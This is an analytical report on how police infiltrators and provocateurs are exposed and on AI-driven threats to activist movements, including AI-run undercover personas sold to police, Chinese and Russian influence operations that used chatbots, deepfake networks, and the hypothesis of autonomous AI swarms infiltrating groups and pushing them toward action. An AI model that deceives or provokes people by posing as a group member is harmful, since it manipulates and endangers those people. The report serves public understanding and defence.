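London's Metropolitan Police set up the Special Demonstration Squad in 1968 and placed its officers in political groups, often for years. One of them, Richard Clark, took the name of a dead child, Rick Gibson. In autumn 1974 he enrolled as a student and offered his help to the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland. The movement had no local branch, so he helped found one.

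The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) describes Clark's rise from branch secretary to the movement's London organiser. Richard Chessum, who founded the branch with him, thought Clark understood little of the politics he professed, but Clark was willing to do the work and stayed out of factional quarrels. Clark also had sexual relationships with at least two activists, and probably four.

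Clark then applied to join Big Flame, a small socialist group that checked its recruits. A fellow activist recalls in Novara Media's *Spy Cops Inquiry* (2021) that Clark had mentioned a relative in the north-east of England. Members of the group went to see her, and she had never heard of him. Clark tried to bluff. In September 1976 two members confronted him in a pub, spreading out on the table the birth and death certificates for the identity he was using, and he left the movement abruptly.

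Activists exposed Clark after he had been undercover for 22 months, which was quick by the standards of infiltration, using a family visit and a public register. But Big Flame feared repercussions and avoided publicity. Inside the police, the story became a cautionary tale, according to a closing statement by lawyers for activists who had known Clark, published by the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023). The squad went on using dead children's names for years. Nobody told other movements about the exposure, so the squad seems to have learned more from it than they did.

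Mark Kennedy belonged to a later unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit. From 2003 he lived among environmental activists as "Mark Stone". Peace News reported that his long-term girlfriend eventually found a passport in his real name, and that he confessed when activists confronted him. He also confirmed that a woman calling herself "Lynn Watson" was another infiltrator. This time the activists did publish, and Peace News' *Spy outed* describes the statement they posted online on 21 October 2010, seven years into the deception.

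### What came out in court

In April 2009 Kennedy joined a plan to occupy the Ratcliffe-on-Soar power station for a week and cut its carbon emissions. He took part in the reconnaissance, joined the team of climbers and recorded the final briefings. Just after midnight on 13 April, police arrested 114 people, including Kennedy, at a school. Twenty of the protesters admitted the plan and argued that it was necessary to prevent deaths. The prosecution answered that they really wanted publicity.

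Kennedy's recordings undercut that answer. The organisers had stressed the reduction in emissions and told everyone to avoid violence and damage to property. The prosecution never gave the recordings to the defence, and on 14 December 2010 a jury convicted all twenty.

By then the activists' statement exposing Kennedy had been online for almost two months, but only the authorities had the recordings. In January 2011 the prosecution dropped a second trial, of six other protesters, after what it called "previously unavailable material" came to light. In July the Court of Appeal quashed the twenty convictions in *Barkshire & Ors, R. v* (2011) and described Kennedy as "arguably, an agent provocateur".

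The word "arguably" matters because the judges did not find that the protesters would have stayed at home without Kennedy. They did not need to decide that, since the withheld evidence was enough to make the convictions unsafe. Kennedy had, however, gone well beyond his authorisation, and the prosecution conceded that some younger activists may have relied on him for advice and support.

In an American case that took longer to unravel, the FBI arrested Eric McDavid in January 2006 for conspiring to bomb targets in northern California. The evidence came mostly from a paid informant, a young woman he knew as "Anna", who had supplied his small group with money, transport and a cabin that the FBI had bugged. McDavid had fallen in love with her. She testified at his trial in 2007, where he argued entrapment, but the jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to almost twenty years.

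In January 2015 a judge released McDavid after prosecutors acknowledged that the defence had never received some of the FBI's material, including affectionate messages between him and Anna. The jury knew about the informant throughout the trial but lacked evidence of how she had kept McDavid's attention, which is important to an entrapment defence.

Courts have an advantage over other routes because they can order the authorities to hand over files. But they generally act only after an arrest, and only if somebody knows or guesses what to ask for. Kennedy's and Anna's roles might have stayed hidden if the police had watched both groups without charging anyone.

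### Britain's public inquiry

Peter Francis, a former member of the Special Demonstration Squad, began talking to the press anonymously in early 2010, months before activists exposed Kennedy. Activists and journalists then unmasked more officers. The Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023) traces its origins to these revelations, including those uncovered by women whom officers had deceived into relationships. Theresa May, then home secretary, announced the inquiry in March 2015. It expected to report within three years but did not hold its first hearings until November 2020.

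The first report of Britain's Undercover Policing Inquiry covers the Special Demonstration Squad's work from 1968 to 1982. Sir John Mitting, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, found that only three of the groups the squad infiltrated had been justifiable targets. The squad helped the police prepare for demonstrations, but Mitting concluded that this did not justify its methods, and that the unit would have come to "a rapid end" if the public had known about them.

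The most serious allegations of provocation concern later years, and Mitting has not yet ruled on them. In July 1987, incendiary devices damaged three branches of Debenhams, a department store chain that sold fur in some shops. The Romford Recorder's *Bob Lambert denies planning Romford and Harrow bomb attacks* reports that six people have implicated Lambert, an undercover officer in the animal rights movement, in the attacks. Lambert denies involvement and has suggested that the witnesses may want revenge.

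One of them, an activist called Geoff Sheppard, went to prison over the fires. He told the Inquiry that he had hesitated because the Romford store had no fur department, but that Lambert had persuaded him it was a legitimate target anyway. The Romford Recorder reports that the fires did almost £9 million of damage in Luton alone. Activists unmasked Lambert as a policeman in 2011, 24 years after the fires. If Sheppard is right, this is classic provocation. But he is a convicted man blaming a police officer, and both men have obvious reasons to shift the responsibility.

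A second alleged incitement involved Carlo Soracchi, an undercover officer who spent years with a small anti-fascist group in London as "Carlo Neri". Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 2 Feb 2026* (2026) summarises the testimony that Joe Batty, a trade unionist, gave in February 2026. Batty said that at a New Year's party at the end of 2002, Soracchi told him and several others that a nearby charity shop was a front for an Italian fascist, and suggested firebombing it. Some of the guests walked drunkenly to the shop, but Batty only banged on the window, and they went back to the party.

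A few days later Soracchi drove Batty past the shop and pointed it out again. Batty, who did not know that Soracchi was a policeman, told him that terrorism "alienates everybody and wins no arguments". Although Batty trusted Soracchi completely, he thought the idea was a bad one, so the message failed at the third link in the chain set out earlier, without Soracchi having to be exposed.

The Inquiry may not finish. Mitting plans to retire after his next report, due in 2027. Closing statements are scheduled for February of that year, according to *Undercover Policing Inquiry* by Hodge Jones & Allen, solicitors for many of the participants. On 16 July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation on how to handle the remaining work, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026). The government calls this an "opportune moment" to consider alternatives that might deliver reform in reasonable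 time, according to Camden New Journal's *Campaigners fear ‘spy cops’ inquiry may be shut down*.

Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors’ Damning Report on State’s Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) lists the alternatives as a narrower inquiry, a review without legal powers, or voluntary disclosure by the police. The group speaks for people the police spied on, and it blames the delays on police applications for secrecy. It also points out that the Inquiry has yet to examine Kennedy's unit, and that the minister overseeing the consultation was the policing minister during part of Kennedy's deployment. As of November 2026, ministers had not decided.

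### The cases nobody can study

In a 1974 article, *Thoughts on a Neglected Category of Social Movement Participant*, Marx asked what turns an informant into a provocateur. He collected 34 American cases, and in about two-thirds of them the agents appeared to have gone beyond gathering information to active provocation. He attributed much of this to the job itself. An agent has to look committed, and handlers want news of plots, so an agent with nothing to report is under pressure to exaggerate or to help something happen.

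Batty gave evidence that he and some friends had gone to a gym a couple of times, but Soracchi reported that the group "has been in training for the past four weeks" and expected this to help in fights with fascists. Batty thought Soracchi was trying to justify his posting.

Marx could study only agents whose roles had become public, so his two-thirds figure doesn't measure the share of all infiltrators who provoke. A trial over a bomb plot is much more likely to expose an agent than years of taking notes at branch meetings. The Undercover Policing Inquiry provides a rare check because it began with a police unit's whole staff, not just the officers activists had caught.

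The Inquiry recovered about 2,600 of the squad's reports from April 1975 to May 1978. About 1,400 dealt with the identities and lives of individuals, and only about 200 mentioned plans for events that might affect public order. Managers encouraged officers to become treasurers or membership secretaries, but not to take roles that involved "direction setting and incitement". Some still ended up organising marches. Provocation seems to have been much rarer here than in Marx's sample, but the comparison is rough because an officer who had urged somebody to commit arson would probably not have put it in a report.

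Selection also distorts estimates of how long infiltrators go undetected. Suppose that each infiltrator has a 5% chance of being exposed in each year of a five-year posting, and no chance afterwards. About 23% would then be caught, on average in their third year. Someone studying only those cases would conclude that movements find infiltrators within about three years, when they actually miss more than three-quarters of them.

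Failed provocations are especially likely to go unrecorded. Nobody would have investigated a drunken conversation about a charity shop if the man who started it had not turned out to be a policeman. The known cases therefore probably make provocation look more successful and less common than it is.

### Exposure without a human agent

When AI replaces an infiltrator, the clearest loss is physical evidence, such as boots that can be photographed or a passport that a girlfriend can find. Defectors could still expose an operation. Lopukhin was an official who had known an agent, and a state or company that runs fake activists will also have managers, contractors and accountants who could talk, or whom a court or later government could question. But one person with a laptop can run several personas without telling anyone.

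Stolen documents may also persuade fewer people than they did in 1971. An agency could now disown a leaked memorandum by calling it an AI forgery, and readers would have some reason to wonder whether it was. The attorney general was visibly anxious to suppress the Media papers, which suggested they were authentic.

Big Flame's method still partly works. An invented persona has no death certificate to find, but it also has no old schoolfriends, and nobody has ever met it. A recruit who has found a reason to avoid every meeting for a year is worth noticing. British undercover officers often made themselves indispensable by owning a van or a large car, and as drivers they heard about plans early and learned where everybody lived. A persona cannot give anyone a lift, so it has to earn trust and gather information entirely through conversation.

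When a fake message impersonates a real leader, that leader can disown it the same day, which is much faster than any method of exposure in the archives. However, the denial shows only that the message is false, not who made it. The Panthers more or less recognized that the letters from "Matthews" were fake, but they did not know who had written them and came to suspect one another.

To find the author, investigators follow traces that Azef never left, such as registration details, internet addresses, payments, or a portrait that turns up on several accounts. Commercial AI services may also keep logs of what their customers typed. Outside researchers have exposed whole online networks from the traces they could find, but companies hold most of this evidence. A company can search its records in an afternoon, whereas the Senate needed years, but it may have no duty to tell the movement what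 it finds. Someone who runs a downloaded voice model on a private computer leaves no log with a provider.

An operator's account also doesn't show who paid for the work. Finding that out may still require a court or a public inquiry, and their powers are limited. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's terms of reference include police operations "conducted through online media" but exclude the intelligence services and private firms. Ministers may now curtail the part of the Inquiry that covers the years when British police are most likely to have run online personas.

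The delays in the table run from the start of the deception, except in the two court cases, where they run from the arrests to the disclosure of the withheld evidence.

| Case | Route | Delay | Decisive evidence | In time to prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yevno Azef, Russia | Former police chief's confirmation | About 15 years | Lopukhin's testimony and a failed alibi | No |
| COINTELPRO, United States | Burglary, lawsuit, Senate inquiry | 15 years to the burglary, 20 to the final report | The FBI's own files | Not for the Panthers, but the FBI closed the programme within weeks of the burglary |
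| Montebello, Canada | Challenge on the spot and bystander video | 3 days | Matching boots, then a police admission | Apparently yes |
| Grenades, South Africa | Amnesty testimony | 11 years | A police general's confession | No |
| "Rick Gibson", Britain | Activists' background check | 22 months | Birth and death certificates | It ended his rise, but did not stop the squad |
| Mark Kennedy, Britain | Partner's discovery and confrontation | 7 years | A passport in his real name | Not for the Ratcliffe protesters |
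| Ratcliffe trial, Britain | Disclosure after conviction | 21 months | Kennedy's recordings | In time to stop the second trial, but not the first |
| Eric McDavid, United States | Disclosure after conviction | Almost 9 years | Withheld messages from the informant | No |

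## Fake activist accounts and AI-run personas

Technology companies have used their own account records to expose fake online activists run by American white nationalists and by operators in Russia and China. The earliest operations had no generative AI, so they give some idea of how effective a fake activist could be without it.

### Rival rallies in Houston

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posted on social media as invented Americans. Its Facebook page "Blacktivist" posed as a Black group campaigning against police violence. When CNN exposed the page in September 2017, it had about 360,000 likes, more than the official Black Lives Matter page. The Senate Intelligence Committee later reported that people had liked, shared or otherwise engaged with its posts 11.2 million times.

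Two other IRA pages called opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston at noon on 21 May 2016. "Heart of Texas" called one against the "Islamization of Texas", and "United Muslims of America", which used the name of a real organisation, called the other to defend Islamic knowledge. Richard Burr, the committee's chairman, said that advertising the two events had cost about $200.

According to press accounts, about a dozen people joined the anti-Muslim protest and several dozen opposed them. The two groups shouted at each other across the street, but there was no serious violence. By Burr's figures, the two pages had about 254,000 and 328,000 followers, so hardly any of them came, though most presumably lived far from Houston.

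Facebook told the committee in January 2018 that IRA pages had created 129 events. About 338,300 accounts viewed them and 62,500 said they would attend, but Facebook did not know how many of the events took place. Facebook's best-known estimate, that IRA posts may have reached 126 million Americans, includes everyone whose feed might have contained at least one post over more than two years.

An invented organiser cannot turn up to an event, so the IRA needed real people who could. According to Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, its staff would ask an American who had shown interest to coordinate the event, saying that they themselves had a prior commitment or were elsewhere in the country.

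In April 2016 Heber Brown III, a pastor and activist in Baltimore, noticed Blacktivist promoting a march in the city and asked who was behind it. The account admitted that it was not local. Brown could tell that outsiders were organising in his city, but not that they were Russian. Facebook discovered the Russian link in 2017 by looking for political advertisements with Russian connections and then tracing related accounts. Congress made the Houston story public that November.

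### A call to violence from "antifa"

On 31 May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a new Twitter account, @ANTIFA_US, told its "comrades" that they would move into white residential areas that night and take what was theirs. "Antifa" is a loose label for militant anti-fascists, who have no national leadership to issue such an order. Twitter suspended the account and said the next day that it belonged to Identity Evropa, a white nationalist group. By then Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, had shared a screenshot with his millions of Instagram followers.

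The account had only a few hundred followers, and there is no sign that any anti-fascist obeyed it. Although the message was worded as an order to activists, it could still do damage by frightening outsiders, and a crude fake from an unknown account was enough for that. That week, armed residents in several American towns came out expecting busloads of antifa, which never arrived. Many similar rumours were circulating, so nobody can say how much this tweet contributed.

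Twitter found the link using account data the public could not see, and it published its conclusion without the evidence. The attribution is plausible, but accepting it requires trusting the company.

### What a null result can show

The best study of whether the Russian accounts changed minds is by Gregory Eady and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They matched survey answers from almost 1,500 Americans, collected in several rounds during 2016, to the posts that could have appeared in each person's Twitter feed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

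One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and this exposure was mostly among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

This is good evidence that the IRA's tweets did not swing large numbers of voters, but much weaker evidence about provocation. The study covered Twitter, while Blacktivist was mostly active on Facebook and the Houston rallies were Facebook events. It measured opinions and votes, not whether anyone went to a rally or stopped trusting a fellow activist. It also compared people who happened to see more or fewer of the tweets, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

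A survey of that size is also badly suited to finding rare reactions, so an average effect close to zero is compatible with a few people doing something serious. Suppose one person in 500 would do something drastic after seeing such posts. A random sample of 1,500 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no such person ($0.998^{1500} \approx 0.05$), and two or three of them would barely change the average. One in 500 of Blacktivist's followers would be 720 people. There is no reason to think the true rate was close to that, and Houston suggests it was much lower.

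Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite the same null result but do not conclude from it that the IRA failed, because the IRA also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust. They take the episode as a sign of how costly and slow human-run accounts are.

### Personas for sale to the police

Police forces can now buy AI-run personas that pose as activists. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* describes Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue, whose personas talk to suspects by text message and on social media. According to internal documents and contracts that the outlet obtained through public records requests, the intended targets are suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

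American police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch. One contract, with Pinal County in Arizona, was worth $360,000. The sample characters included a "radicalized" persona, a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman who liked baking and activism. 404 Media found that Overwatch had led to no known arrests as of the summer before its report, probably summer 2024.

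That could mean the product doesn't work, that investigations were still running, or that police used what they learned without mentioning where it came from. The records also don't show whether any persona ever spoke to a real protester or, if one did, whether it joined a group or suggested any action.

Overwatch is therefore evidence that police are buying synthetic personas to gather intelligence, but not that they are using them for provocation. A persona that asks what time a march starts is an infiltrator, and becomes a provocateur only when it urges the marchers to bring something to throw. Human undercover officers have sometimes moved from infiltration to provocation under pressure from their handlers. Software doesn't face that pressure, but a company that has to justify a $360,000 contract has a similar reason to want results, and a persona built to win the confidence of angry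 people might do so by agreeing with them too strongly. Complete chat logs would show whether that happens, and they should exist, whereas in-person conversations usually go unrecorded.

### An operator's status reports

Much more is known about an operation in China, because someone who worked on it used ChatGPT for editing. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that it banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this person asked the model to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The model refused. A couple of weeks later the user asked for help wording a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

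The user's other reports described a much wider programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one, 300 people worked on it in a single province. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, including stoking tensions within dissident communities. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the effort "industrialized".

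Several of the tactics involved impersonating the dissidents. The operators said they had created dozens of copies of the X account of Hui Bo, a critic of the party, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. They also said they had set up accounts in the names of leading dissidents on Bluesky, a rival network, before those dissidents could start using it. OpenAI found five apparent copies of Hui there, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches imitating two others. These copies can do harm without convincing anyone of anything in particular, because if followers can't tell which account is real, the dissident loses a way to reach them and to deny forgeries.

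Operators also targeted Hui with something close to classic provocation. According to the user, they posted abusive replies to him until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about what he had written, hoping X's moderation system would punish him. By late November 2025 X had restricted his account, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. This method can work without AI if the target can be provoked into arguing and the platform acts on complaints.

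Like the FBI's memoranda, these status reports are better evidence of intent than of results, but OpenAI could check some claims against public posts. In one, the user described a fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account from that August in the name of Jie's funeral committee.

Most of the public posts drew little attention. Videos attacking Takaichi had four views at most. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The reports also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped. OpenAI could not verify this but thought it should not be dismissed, since the operators combined online abuse with threats to relatives and, according to the user, a visit from men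 dressed as US immigration officials. Share counts are nearly useless for judging harassment, because an insult can reach its target even if nobody else reads it.

It is unclear how much of this was AI. The user said that teams had experimented with Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, and that they used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. But the operation employed hundreds of people, and none of the online material that OpenAI identified seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The case came to light through a lapse that using one of the local models would have avoided.

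OpenAI's follow-up report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), covers two other groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one group seem to have worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and urged a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's failings. One of their internal documents recommended building trustworthy personas with ordinary daily lives. They also asked OpenAI's model for insults aimed at Li Ying, the dissident known as "Teacher Li", whom the earlier operation had also harassed, but the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

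Again few people responded. The same operators also posed as ordinary Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest here. Disclosures like this can also hurt real campaigners if opponents use them to portray the campaigners as Chinese fronts. However, OpenAI does say that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns and that it found no meaningful spread beyond their own accounts.

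The case closest to planned provocation in these disclosures involves a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Russian media network. The user sketched options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests on the ground. The user's plans covered several African countries, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so they may have been only a sales pitch.

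### Stolen Faces

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network that did find an audience. At least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, posted 3,201 videos between 7 August and 4 November 2026, and people played them 22.1 million times. The videos showed real influencers, some of them Canadian, apparently talking about tariffs, job losses and Alberta's referendum.

The operators took a short clip of a real person, kept the head, hair and hands, and used AI to redraw the mouth to fit a new synthetic voice. In June, an American creator, Ashley Hetherington, had posted a video about dating as a Christian woman. In October, 21 seconds of it reappeared, looped forwards and backwards for more than three minutes, in which Hetherington appeared to discuss Canada's economy. Steel compared the two versions frame by frame. The hair and eyes matched closely, with correlations of 0.90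 and 0.84 (1 would be identical), but the mouth reached only 0.61. Shared formats, captions and typing errors exposed the rest of the network.

Using real footage probably also helped the videos get past TikTok's automatic checks. The platform labelled only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage as AI-generated. CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026) reports that only 6.3% of commenters called a video inauthentic or propaganda, and that one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person, for instance to say thank you. This doesn't show that the other 93.7% believed the videos, since people who suspect a fake may not say so.

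*AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) reports that the political commentator Cole Bennett learned from followers who knew his work that videos were circulating with his face and somebody else's words. Such videos may work best on viewers who have never seen the real person, in which case the face makes the speaker seem sincere but adds no particular authority.

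The network's purpose is unclear. It took both sides of the trade dispute between Canada and the United States, sometimes using the same person's likeness. In one video the creator Andrei Jikh seemed to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. The accounts had no visible income and did not follow any government's position. Their hours of activity suggested that they were run from East or Southeast Asia, and some had Chinese-language settings. CityNews lists the researchers' guesses, which include building an audience for later use, testing a tool and working for a paying client. TikTok announced on 13 November, the day after the findings were published, that it had removed accounts in the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

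The total of 22.1 million plays is large, but it averages about 6,900 per video, and one person can account for many plays. The most popular story, an invented 48-hour ultimatum from President Trump, had 5.1 million plays across 161 videos. Nobody has shown that any viewer changed their mind, joined a boycott or fell out with a neighbour as a result. The network also made no known attempt to get a movement to act. It is most useful as evidence on the first two links in the chain, reach and apparent authenticity, and offers almost no evidence on the third.

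OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single ChatGPT prompt by the Rybar-linked user. The most popular, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The size of the account seemed to matter far more than the text. The Canadian network, however, got some 18 million plays on TikTok with only about 30,000 followers in Canada and the United States, where most of its followers were. Most viewers presumably saw the videos because TikTok recommended them. A provocateur without a following may therefore do better on a platform that recommends strangers' videos, though these will seldom reach a specific group, such as the members of one union branch.

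### The argument about swarms

People seem to have been in charge of the accounts in all these operations, except possibly Overwatch. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that this is about to change. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

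Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents could map a social network, pick out receptive-looking communities to infiltrate, and learn each one's slang and grievances. They could then stay for months, which would be absurdly expensive with human staff. When many apparently independent members voice the same opinion, people tend to take it as the group's view and shift towards it. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents might work from the edges of a network, where mobilisation often begins, and could push groups into action or scare them out of it. In a protest movement, twenty fake members might claim, with a little more conviction each week, that peaceful marches have achieved nothing.

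They also expect false accusations. Once people know that swarms exist, anyone can accuse a real member of being a bot, which would be snitch-jacketing without forged documents. Some operators might welcome exposure, because it would lead a group to distrust its own discussions.

The paper states that these claims are conditional. A later paper that builds on it, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), is more cautious about the present, finding that the components are already emerging but that there is no proof fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It also distinguishes a swarm from human operators who use AI to run many accounts, a description that fits the Chinese operation. However, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, point to companies such as GoLaxy and Doublespeed as signs that producing AI personas is becoming an industry.

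The strongest sceptical reply is that posts were never scarce, and the extra ones a swarm produces still have to compete for people's attention. This extends Simon and Altay's case about elections. In *Generative AI and elections*, they call current fears "overblown in light of the available evidence", and *Don't Panic Yet* adds that social and personal circumstances often affect how people vote more than anything AI-generated does. Simon and Altay were not answering the swarm paper, but the Chinese unit's figures fit their view well. If 50,000 posts yield 150 modest successes, ten times as many might yield 1,500, or hardly more than 150 if the audience is already ignoring such posts.

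An AI-run persona in a group chat of forty people does not have to compete with the national news, as a public broadcast would. It has to be good company and useful. Language models can be good company, and they can do much of the useful work that happens online. After a year, the persona is also a familiar source. However, it has no say in important decisions if the group makes them face to face. Members may also trust the persona without doing what it suggests. When an undercover officer proposed firebombing a charity shop, his friends went back to the party instead.

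A documented case of an AI persona gaining entry to a private group, with a record of what members did at its suggestion, would narrow the disagreement between the two sides. None of the disclosures above contains such a case. That is only slightly reassuring, because the disclosures come from public posts, purchasing records and one person's habit of having reports proofread. A convincing persona in a closed chat, run on its operator's own computer, would probably not appear in any of these sources.

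## Reported AI fakes that discredited or divided movements

Two of the AI fakes of real activists reported since 2023 closely resemble the forged letters of the past. One is a video in which a union's chief negotiator attacks the contract he had negotiated, and the other is a supposedly leaked call between exiled dissidents. The other fakes involved mass-produced videos of a politician, altered photographs of protesters, and obscene letters. No report shows that any of them split a movement.

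### A negotiator attacks his own deal

In late 2023, members of SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and broadcasters, voted on the contract that had ended a strike of almost four months. During the campaign, a fake video on Instagram showed Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, making false claims about the contract and urging members to reject it. He strongly supported the contract. Crabtree-Ireland (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* that the fake was "deceptively impressive looking, and sounding" and that its maker was unknown.

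The caption disclosed in small print that the video was a deepfake, but many members never read that far. A saboteur would have little reason to include a disclaimer. The maker may have been a member who disliked the deal and thought the small print made the video fair. In that case, it was a dirty trick in a genuine internal argument, with no outside opponent involved.

Crabtree-Ireland learned of the fake video when people who knew him texted, emailed and phoned to ask why he had made it, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. Tens of thousands of people had seen it by the time Instagram took it down after five days. He could correct anyone who contacted him, but it is unclear how soon a denial reached everyone else.

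Many union members asked Crabtree-Ireland why he opposed the contract, which suggests that they had believed the fake video even though it contradicted months of his work. They only meant to complain, but by contacting him they also checked the video through a second channel.

The ballot is useful evidence because it recorded what people did. *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over* (Dalton, 2023) reports that all 145,000 members could vote between 13 November and 5 December. The union's statement, quoted in The Press and Journal, gave the result as 78.33% to 21.67% in favour, on a turnout of 38.15%. That is about 43,300 votes to 12,000, so some 15,700 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat the contract.

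Many of those who voted no had other reasons. The main cause of dissent was the contract's terms on AI, and the actors Justine Bateman and Matthew Modine publicly opposed the contract on those grounds. Crabtree-Ireland thought that 99% would probably have voted yes without the AI issue.

The totals could still hide a smaller effect. If 30,000 voters had seen the video and one in twenty of them, or 1,500, had switched from yes to no, the yes vote would have fallen from 81% to 78.3%, and nobody could have detected the change from the totals. In a closer vote, 1,500 switches would have reversed any yes majority of less than 3,000. Crabtree-Ireland told the senators that tens of thousands of people "were misled", according to the hearing record in Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*. But that seems to be the number who saw the video, and some of them presumably read the caption or already knew it was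 false.

### A leaked call between exiles

The makers of the fake Hong Kong call, in which three exiles appeared to discuss their fear of extradition, targeted a much smaller community. In The Strategist's view, the aim was to make Hongkongers distrust the British government and to spread fear among campaigners.

A Facebook page called Yellowbrainclown posted the video on 26 July 2025, and within two hours 22 other accounts had shared it to 17 Facebook groups. One account, "Pocky Miu", posted it to two community groups and two pro-Beijing groups within the same minute. Twelve of the accounts had joined their groups between January and June that year, so the operation may have been months in preparation. However, The Strategist found no sign of the hired commenters and friendly Hong Kong media that usually amplify Chinese operations, and concluded that the video was probably an early test.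 The Strategist presumes that the Chinese government or a group serving it was responsible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

The video was visibly crude, and a public warning followed within three days. On 29 July, a news brief from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2025) cited a post on X by Carmen Lau, a former Hong Kong district councillor living in Britain. Lau warned that state-backed campaigns had started using deepfake videos of exiled activists to sow discord. She was probably referring to this video, though the brief does not identify it.

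The video might have failed even if it had been better made. The British government really was considering renewed extradition cooperation with Hong Kong, and the campaign group Hong Kong Watch publicly warned that this would "endanger many pro-democracy activists now living in the UK". The fake activists were saying roughly the same thing in private. That made the conversation plausible, but it gave followers little reason to turn against the speakers, unlike the FBI's forged letters, in which comrades complained about one another.

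There is no documented effect on the exiles. Even if they became more anxious that week, it would be hard to attribute that to the video, because Hong Kong's police had just issued arrest warrants for 19 activists overseas.

### Hundreds of fake lectures

Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister, has had to deal with far more fakes. In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, Varoufakis (2026) writes that he first learned of them when a colleague sent a message congratulating him on a video talk. He watched for a couple of minutes, wondering why he couldn't remember recording it. Then he noticed that in the video he was sitting at his desk in Athens, wearing a blue shirt that had never left his island home.

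Hundreds more fake videos of Varoufakis have since appeared on YouTube and social media. They appear to show him lecturing on world affairs, and they mix things he might have said with things he never would. One batch in January 2026 showed him making fictitious remarks about events in Venezuela. The videos seem aimed at a general audience, and it is not known who makes them. Their makers may have no political purpose and may just want to earn money from views.

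Yanis Varoufakis filled in complaint forms for Google, Meta and other companies about AI fakes of himself. After a week or more they removed some of the videos and channels, but these quickly reappeared in other forms, and he soon gave up. Supporters send him clips and ask, "Yanis, did you really say that?" Opponents share them as proof that he is an idiot. UnHerd's *The deepfake era has begun* (2025) describes him as one of the most synthesised figures on YouTube. This is good evidence that the fakes confuse people, but Varoufakis does not report losing supporters.

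There are too many fakes for him to deny each one. He could tell people to distrust every video of him, but then they would doubt the real ones too. He sees some hope that viewers who cannot tell who is speaking might start judging arguments on their merits. That could work for a lecture on geopolitics, but not for a message that tomorrow's march has moved to another square. Such a message contains no argument to judge, and its value depends entirely on who sent it.

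### Smiles and tears

In two other cases, somebody altered a genuine photograph of a protester and used the protester's face to discredit the protest. These are image manipulation rather than impersonation, since nobody attributed an invented statement to the protester.

On 28 May 2023 police in Delhi detained a group of India's leading wrestlers, who had been protesting for more than a month. The wrestlers accused the head of their federation, Brij Bhushan Sharan Singh, of sexual harassment. Singh, a member of parliament for the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), denied it. A selfie from the police bus showed the medallists Vinesh and Sangeeta Phogat unsmiling. People posted a version altered to show them and their teammates grinning, to persuade the Indian public that the protest was staged.

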